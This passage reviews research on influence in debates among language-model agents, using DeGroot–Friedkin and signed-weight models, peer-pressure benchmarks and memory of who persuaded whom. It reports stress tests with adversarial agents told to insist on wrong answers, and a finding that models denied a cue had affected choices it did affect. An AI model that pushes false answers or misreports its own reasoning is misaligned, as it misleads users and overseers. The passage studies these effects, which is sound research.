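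The effect of the adversaries' style depended on the decider. Three adversaries that emphasised their expertise, their logic or the emotional stakes lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B no more than three neutral ones did. They lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by up to seven points on ambiguous BBQ questions but had no extra effect when the text contained the answer.

*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* reports experiments with a leader and a misleading adviser in which the outcome also depended on who spoke first and how subtle the error was.

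Ko and colleagues instructed every adversary in their study to insist on a wrong answer and gave none a chance to repeat it. The differences between the adversaries therefore came from how the listener weighed their messages, and a measure of stubbornness alone would not predict those differences.

### A trusted adversary or a repelled one

In the three-agent debate with a repelling tie, one agent moved away from another, which lost power, and the third agent gained it. An adversary that the others still trust should gain power instead. The two cases differ in the sign of w, and stubbornness magnifies the effect in both.

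In the complete network with ψ = 0.8, if the cooperative agents move away from the adversary with w = −0.05, the adversary's answer has a weight of −25 percent in each cooperative agent's final opinion. The more strongly the adversary supports an option, the less likely the others think that option is. Even a slight aversion has a large effect when the adversary repeats its answer and the others react to one another.

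The experiments with adversaries mostly fit the pattern expected when cooperative agents trust the adversary. The cooperative agents adopted its wrong answer, and did so more often when its position was central or its trust score was high. If they had been moving away from its answer, a more central position would have made them less likely to adopt it.

The results of Ko and colleagues also show no sign of repulsion. If the decider had moved away from the adversary's option, a lone adversary could have made the decider more accurate. But replacing one honest peer with an adversary never raised accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points on any group of questions from BBQ or MMLU-Pro, and often lowered it.

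These experiments could still have missed some repulsion. When trust scores reduced the adversary's success to 2 percent, the listeners may have been ignoring it or moving away from it. The success rate counts only switches from right to wrong answers, so it would be near zero in both cases. An experimenter could distinguish them by comparing the probability that the cooperative agents choose the adversary's option with and without the adversary present. Repulsion would make that probability lower when the adversary is present.

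The published results also cannot show whether a third agent gained power, because they report the adversary's success or the group's accuracy but not how the cooperative agents shared the remaining influence.

### Evidence of repulsion between language models

Earlier experiments found many cases where a model moved away from a peer's view, but most did not check what the model would have done without the peer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used a stronger design, adding cues that favoured one option or the other to prompts about moral dilemmas and comparing the models' choices with those they made without a cue.

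In triage dilemmas, where a model chooses whom to help first, cues against the model's clear existing preference backfired 26.1 percent of the time, and cues in favour of it backfired 13.1 percent of the time. In a second set, of everyday dilemmas, only 0.2 percent of cues backfired.

Language models can therefore move in the opposite direction to an influence. But a model with a fixed negative weight would move against the cue whichever way it pointed, while these reactions depended strongly on the model's own preference and the type of question. The cues also came from the prompt rather than from another agent in a debate.

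In 78 percent of significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected its choice. An experimenter who asks agents whom they distrust might therefore miss a negative weight.

In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026), each agent had an assigned stance and level of stubbornness, read a post from another agent, and then chose a new stance from eleven levels. The instructions on stubbornness did not say in which direction the agent should move, so an agent could move away from an opposing post (repulsion).

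However, the study's main measures don't isolate such moves. They track how spread out opinions are, how far they are from neutral, and how often an agent becomes more extreme after a post from its own side. The agents also had no memory and never replied to one another, so the study simulated social media rather than a debate.

In some simulations, the repulsion comes from a rule the researchers programmed. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The model chose whether an agent accepted, rejected or ignored another agent's argument. The program then moved the agent's opinion on a seven-point scale, one step closer to the other agent's if it accepted the argument and one step further away if it rejected it, and left the opinion unchanged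 if it ignored the argument.

Their starting conditions also hide most of the repulsion. All agents began at one end of the scale or the other, so an agent that rejected the opposite view had no room to move further away. When agents didn't know their neighbours' opinions, groups of Gemma 3 4B stayed split in half for all 100 rounds, which would happen whether the agents rejected one another's arguments or ignored them. Groups of Llama 3.2 3B usually shifted toward agreeing that the ship was the same, unless agents met only others on their own side.

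Other evidence suggests that many models are too agreeable for strong repulsion. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) reports that agents often accepted one another's opinions too readily. Llama agents accepted almost any opinion, while Mistral agents were much less likely to accept negative ones. In He and colleagues' dialogues, the agents' average openness to one another was above 80 percent for every model.

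Committee members usually kept their initial option, so Qian's hostile instructions didn't create a repelling tie, even though instructions to disagree should be the easiest way to create one. An instruction to oppose whatever another agent proposes might work better, but it could create an opposing tie instead, since an agent that must disagree would have to move even when it already shares the speaker's opinion.

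No study appears to estimate negative weights from a debate between language models, whether or not the agents are told to disagree. Experimenters could use such an estimate to check whether an adversary's power changes sign when the other agents stop trusting it.

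## Whether influence carries over from one question to the next

The trust scores that Abedini and colleagues attached to messages carried information from earlier questions to later ones. These scores changed how much the agents trusted one another, whereas reflected appraisal changes how much weight an agent gives its own opinion.

The signed model's most extreme prediction depends on this feedback. In the three-agent debate where agent 2 gives agent 3 a weight of −0.3, agent 1 has 52 percent of the power in the first debate and eventually holds all of it. If nothing carried over between debates, its share would stay at 52 percent.

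### Trust in others and trust in oneself

Earlier debates could change an agent's weights in several ways. Suppose an agent gives itself a weight of 0.4 and agents B and C 0.3 each.

| After some earlier debates | Weight on itself | Weight on B | Weight on C | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It trusts B more than C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Interaction matrix |
| It trusts itself more | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Self-weight |
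| It trusts both B and C more | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Self-weight |

Reflected appraisal covers only changes in self-weight that follow from the agent's own power. In the last row, growing trust in everyone else produces the same weights as a loss of self-confidence would. An experimenter can't tell the two apart from how far the agent moves, and so has to vary the agent's own record separately from its peers' records.

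### Evidence from groups of people

Friedkin tested reflected appraisal on 50 groups of four college students. Each group discussed five issues in turn, three about how much risk to accept and two about sums of money to award. The students sat in separate rooms and talked in pairs by telephone. Each group kept the same communication network throughout. Before and after each discussion, the students recorded their opinions, and afterward they also rated how much each member had influenced them.

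Friedkin calculated self-weights from how far the students moved. The calculation uses a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen update in which self-weight and stubbornness are the same number, w:

$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{w} = \frac{\text{own final opinion} - \text{own initial opinion}}{\text{others' average final opinion} - \text{own final opinion}}$$

If a student moves from 40 to 50 while the others finish at an average of 60, both differences are 10 and w is about 0.38. The formula did not work when a group reached full agreement, so a student who had moved got a self-weight of 0 and one who hadn't got a 1. This measure is crude because a student who happened to start at the group's eventual answer counts as completely closed to influence.

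Friedkin and colleagues later ran a longer experiment in which 30 groups of four undergraduates discussed 15 issues in random order. On each issue, they judged how confident a person should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff. After each discussion, each member divided 100 points between themselves and the others according to whose opinions had shaped their own. The share they kept was their self-weight.

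| | Friedkin | Friedkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 50 | 30 |
| Issues per group | 5 | 15 |
| Source of self-weight | Movement of opinions | Points kept for oneself |
| Average self-weight | About 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Rise in next self-weight when power is 0.1 higher | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both experiments found that people with more power on one issue tended to have a higher self-weight on the next. But the DeGroot–Friedkin model sets the new self-weight equal to the old power, so it predicts 0.1 in the last row. It also predicts an average self-weight of 0.25 in a group of four, far less than the members who divided up points kept for themselves.

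The link was stronger when Friedkin and colleagues used a person's average power over all earlier issues. An average that was 0.1 higher was associated with a self-weight on the next issue that was 0.05 higher after the first issue and 0.17 higher after the fourteenth. They interpret this as the effect of an accumulating history.

Lasting differences between people could produce the same pattern without any feedback. Someone who is always stubborn will tend to have high power and a high self-weight on every issue, and an average over more issues measures that tendency with less noise. If random variation in power between issues had three times the variance of the lasting differences, the measured effect would be 3.3 times as large after fourteen issues as after one, compared with about 3.5 times in the reported results.

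Friedkin and colleagues also calculated power from the same points they used to measure self-weight. A member who kept 80 points every time would appear powerful on one issue and have a high self-weight on the next, even if the first had no effect on the second. Friedkin's earlier analysis reduces this problem by controlling for the previous self-weight. A stronger test would randomly vary how much influence people believe they had.

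### What weak feedback would do to the signed debate

Who dominates depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. As a rough illustration, we can put the human estimates into the three-agent debate with a weight of −0.3, keeping DeGroot's rule within each debate. Agent 1 ends up with about 53 percent of the power using the feedback from Friedkin's experiment, and about 61 percent using the effect of the most recent issue from the longer experiment. Only the effect of average power late in the longer series is steep enough to make agent 1 completely closed to influence, and lasting differences between people may have inflated that estimate.

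The human groups did not become dictatorships either. If one member had complete control, every discussion would have ended in agreement on that member's initial opinion. Of the 450 discussions in the longer experiment, 32 percent ended in agreement on one member's initial opinion, 31 percent in a compromise and 37 percent in disagreement.

Even with perfect feedback, the first leader may not stay in charge. In Friedkin's simulations, where self-weights and relative weights started at random and stubbornness changed with power, nearly every group ended up with a single leader. In five-member groups where everyone influenced everyone else, the member with the most initial power became that leader 57 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. In groups of 25, the rates were 22 percent and 4 percent. A forecast based on the first discussion would therefore do much better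 than chance but still often be wrong.

### What a language model could remember

People leave a meeting with some impression of who got their way, but a language model carries over no memory of a debate unless a program saves the transcript or a summary for it, or someone retrains it before the next debate.

Some debate systems already keep such a record. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent extracts key information from every round after a debate ends and stores it in a memory bank. In later debates, it retrieves the cases most similar to the current state of the discussion. This kind of memory could include who persuaded whom, but designers usually want it to improve answers, so it may keep useful arguments and lose the history of influence.

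A model's self-weight can also rise within a single question because the model sees its own earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in an initial answer when they could see it while considering advice. This can happen even if the model hasn't influenced anyone, so an experimenter who keeps transcripts could mistake it for reflected appraisal.

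### Earlier agreement and later deference

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala et al., 2025) tested how a model's history with other agents affects its answers. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz contest. The model sees earlier questions with its own and its peers' answers, then a new question with the peers' answers. The researchers scripted all the peers' answers to control how often the peers had agreed with the model on earlier questions. They call this percentage the trust level.

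The researchers first asked the model each new question alone to learn which answer it favoured. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B kept an initially correct answer.

| Peers' answer to the new question | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own right answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| The most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| The least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |

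Earlier agreement made the models tested more willing to follow their peers. This could also help them correct errors. When Qwen2.5 14B was wrong and its peers were right, it corrected itself 72.5 percent of the time if they had always agreed before and 67.1 percent if they never had.

The language model's confidence in its own answers stayed roughly constant across trust levels, so Song and colleagues attribute the change to trust in the peers. However, their procedure gives all the peers on a question the same trust level. In the DeGroot–Friedkin model, this means the self-weight falls while the relative weights stay the same, as in the last row of the first table. A test using peers with different histories would show whether the language model also gives some peers more weight relative to others, which would change R.

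The model became easier to sway when its simulated history showed peers always giving the same answers as it did. This fits poorly with reflected appraisal, under which such agreement might count as a sign of influence and make the model harder to sway. But the history showed only matching answers and nobody changing their mind, so it gave little evidence that the model had persuaded anyone. The experiment did not test how a model would respond to a history of winning arguments.

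KAIROS also provides evidence on whether a bad history creates a repelling tie. When peers had always disagreed with the model, it kept its right answer 95.4 percent of the time if they supported that answer and 67.5 percent or more if they opposed it. A repelling tie would have made the model keep its answer less often with their support than with their opposition. A history of constant disagreement reduced the peers' influence, but the influence still appears to have been positive.

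### Relationships stated in the prompt

A designer could also summarise a relationship in the prompt instead of showing its history. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They told groups of three different models how favourably they regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's statements or how they responded to one another's proposals. Each relationship was positive or negative, mutual and fixed throughout the debate.

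On opinion questions, groups with only positive ties reached consensus more often than groups with only negative ties. On factual questions, positive ties usually lowered accuracy compared with prompts that mentioned no relationship. This suggests that models respond to a stated history of trust, but the consensus rate can't show whether negative ties made agents ignore one another or move apart.

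Shen and colleagues also found that telling agents their relationships were neutral produced different results from saying nothing about relationships. A test of memory therefore needs two comparison groups, one with a neutral record and one with no record.

### Remembering whom to consult

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six copies of one model worked together on a series of real exchanges. Each question came with six passages, one per agent, and only two contained evidence. The same two agents held the evidence on every question, but nobody told the others which two.

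Each agent first answered alone. Then, in each of three rounds, it read one agent's latest answer and revised its own. A separate program chose which agent it would read and scored each choice by how good the reader's revised answer was and how much it had improved. The program kept these scores for each pair of agents. After 40 questions, the researchers either saved or erased the scores, and the agents went on to 40 new questions.

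With saved scores, the share of choices that sent an agent to another agent with evidence rose by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points for Gemma-4-31B. The saved scores therefore changed who influenced whom, but they did not reliably improve the final answers. Overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 100, changed by an estimated −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both uncertainty intervals included zero.

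For Qwen, assigning the saved scores to the wrong agents removed almost all the improvement in how agents chose peers, so the benefit depended on remembering which agent was which. For Gemma, the advantage shrank as the agents without saved scores learned too. Agents with saved scores chose an evidence holder 9.6 points more often in the first half of the new questions and 2.2 points more often in the second.

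This kind of memory changes R, because the program directs attention toward agents whose answers have been useful. The memory is outside the language models, so it isn't evidence that the models themselves retain information about who was influential. It also tracks usefulness, measured against a known correct answer, whereas reflected appraisal depends on an agent's power, whether or not that agent was right.

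### Whether self-confidence responds to experience

How much a language model relies on itself can be changed. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model answered a problem itself or passed it to a tool. The sentence changed how often models relied on themselves, but the changes did not depend on whether they could solve the problem. A record that an agent had won the last debate might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this between debating agents.

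Feedback on past answers can also affect a model's confidence, but perhaps too indiscriminately for reflected appraisal, which requires the self-weights of winners and losers to change in opposite directions. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' memory of where items in a conversation had come from. Correcting the models lowered the odds of a higher confidence rating by 14 percent, but whether an answer was right did not predict the model's confidence in it. If success and failure both lowered every agent's self-weight by the same amount, agents that started with equal self-weights would still have equal self-weights afterward.

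In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models on average gave the same reasoning a higher confidence score when the prompt contained additional context. Agents with a transcript might therefore seem more confident than agents without one for reasons unrelated to social power.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving an agent one of two invented records of equal length. In the first, the other agents repeatedly adopted its answers, and in the second, it adopted theirs. Accuracy would be the same in both. If the agent then shifted less toward an identical new message after the first record, even when the message came from an agent that wasn't in the record, that would be evidence for reflected appraisal.

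### How an agent could estimate its own power

An agent with a full transcript still has to work out how powerful it was, and an exact calculation normally requires the whole table of weights.

Under DeGroot's rule, the agents can avoid this by exchanging estimates. Each agent starts with a guess at its own power. To update it, the agent multiplies every agent's estimate, including its own, by the weight that agent gives it, then adds up the results. In the first example, A has a self-weight of 0.8 and gets a weight of 0.4 from B. If both start by guessing 0.5, A's next estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The next two are 0.64 and 0.656, approaching the true value of ⅔. The agents need some coordination because their initial guesses have to add up to 1.

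Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, developed a rule for stubborn agents. Written with the symbols used here, agent i's estimate $p_i$ changes as follows:

$$p_i(k+1) = \frac{\gamma_i}{n} + \gamma_i \sum_j \frac{1-\gamma_j}{\gamma_j}\,w_{ji}\,p_j(k)$$

The first term is the power an agent has from holding on to its initial opinion. The second is the power it gains through agents that listen to it, which is larger when the agent is more stubborn than its listeners. If A and B each have a γ of 0.5, their estimates approach the correct 56 and 44 percent even if both start at zero.

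Tian and colleagues proved that the estimates converge exponentially fast from any starting guesses when every agent is at least slightly stubborn and at least one is not completely stubborn. If agents also use the estimates as their self-weights, then under further conditions the group reaches the same equilibrium as it would if every agent knew its true power.

The rule needs less information than the full calculation, but each agent must still know how stubborn its listeners are and how much weight they give it. Agents in an ordinary debate see only one another's messages. A program could estimate the weights from how opinions moved and report each agent's power before the next question. This would build reflected appraisal into the system, and a researcher would still have to check that the agents changed their self-weights in response.

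### When the network changes with the question

So far the relative weights have stayed the same from one issue to the next. Ye and colleagues allow them to change between issues, as long as they stay fixed within each one. The update is the same as before, except that the centralities now belong to the current issue s:

$$x_i(s+1) = \kappa(s)\,\frac{r_i(s)}{1-x_i(s)}$$

They proved that the effect of the group's starting self-weights still decays exponentially fast. Two groups that debate the same questions with the same sequence of interaction matrices will eventually have the same powers on each question, even if different agents began with the most confidence.

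Ye, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *On the Analysis of the DeGroot-Friedkin Model with Dynamic Relative Interaction Matrices* that when a group returns to the same topics in a regular order, its self-weights can follow a repeating cycle. The forgetting theorem implies that the self-weights approach this cycle.

Suppose three agents alternate between two topics. On the first, agents 2 and 3 each give 80 percent of their attention to agent 1 and the rest to each other, while agent 1 divides its attention evenly between them. On the second, agents 1 and 2 swap roles.

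| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality on the first topic | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Power on the first topic, alternating topics | 0.434 | 0.324 | 0.242 |
| Power on the second topic, alternating topics | 0.324 | 0.434 | 0.242 |
| Long-run power if the group debates only the first topic | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

When the topics alternate, agent 1 loses its long-run majority. Agent 2 has a high self-weight after debating its own strong topic, which leaves agent 1 with slightly less power than its centrality. If agent 3 starts with a self-weight of 0.9 and the others with 0.05 each, agent 3 has 79 percent of the power in the first debate. By the sixth debate, every agent's power is within 0.02 of its value in the long-run cycle.

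The theorem is useful to a forecaster who doesn't know how confident the agents were at the start but knows how they divide their attention on each topic, including the next one. Even if we know every self-weight exactly after the second topic, we can't tell who will lead on the next question without its interaction matrix. If that question favours agent 1 in the same way, agent 1 will lead with 43 percent of the power. If it favours agent 2, agent 2 will lead with 50 percent, and if it favours agent 3, agent 3 will lead with 39 percent.

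A forecaster would face this problem in the debates of Bause and colleagues, where influence varied with the question. Averaging the matrices from earlier questions might not help. In the two-topic example, agents 1 and 2 have equal average centralities, although in every debate one of them clearly leads.

Agents can also end with equal power when the network changes between issues. Ye and colleagues proved that this happens if the attention each agent receives adds up to 1 on every issue, however the individual ties change. For example, power would become equal if, on every question, each agent listened to exactly one other and had exactly one listener, and the group never split into separate parts.

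These proofs require non-negative weights. Luan and colleagues allow repelling ties but keep the interaction matrix fixed, though part of their argument still holds when the matrix changes. If the group reaches consensus on each question and all centralities are positive, an agent whose centrality is ½ or more gains power from that debate to the next. It could therefore keep gaining throughout a series if the repelling ties kept its centrality that high on every question. If agent 2 moved away from agent 3 on some topics and listened to it on others, agent 1 could gain power on the first group of topics and lose it again on the second.
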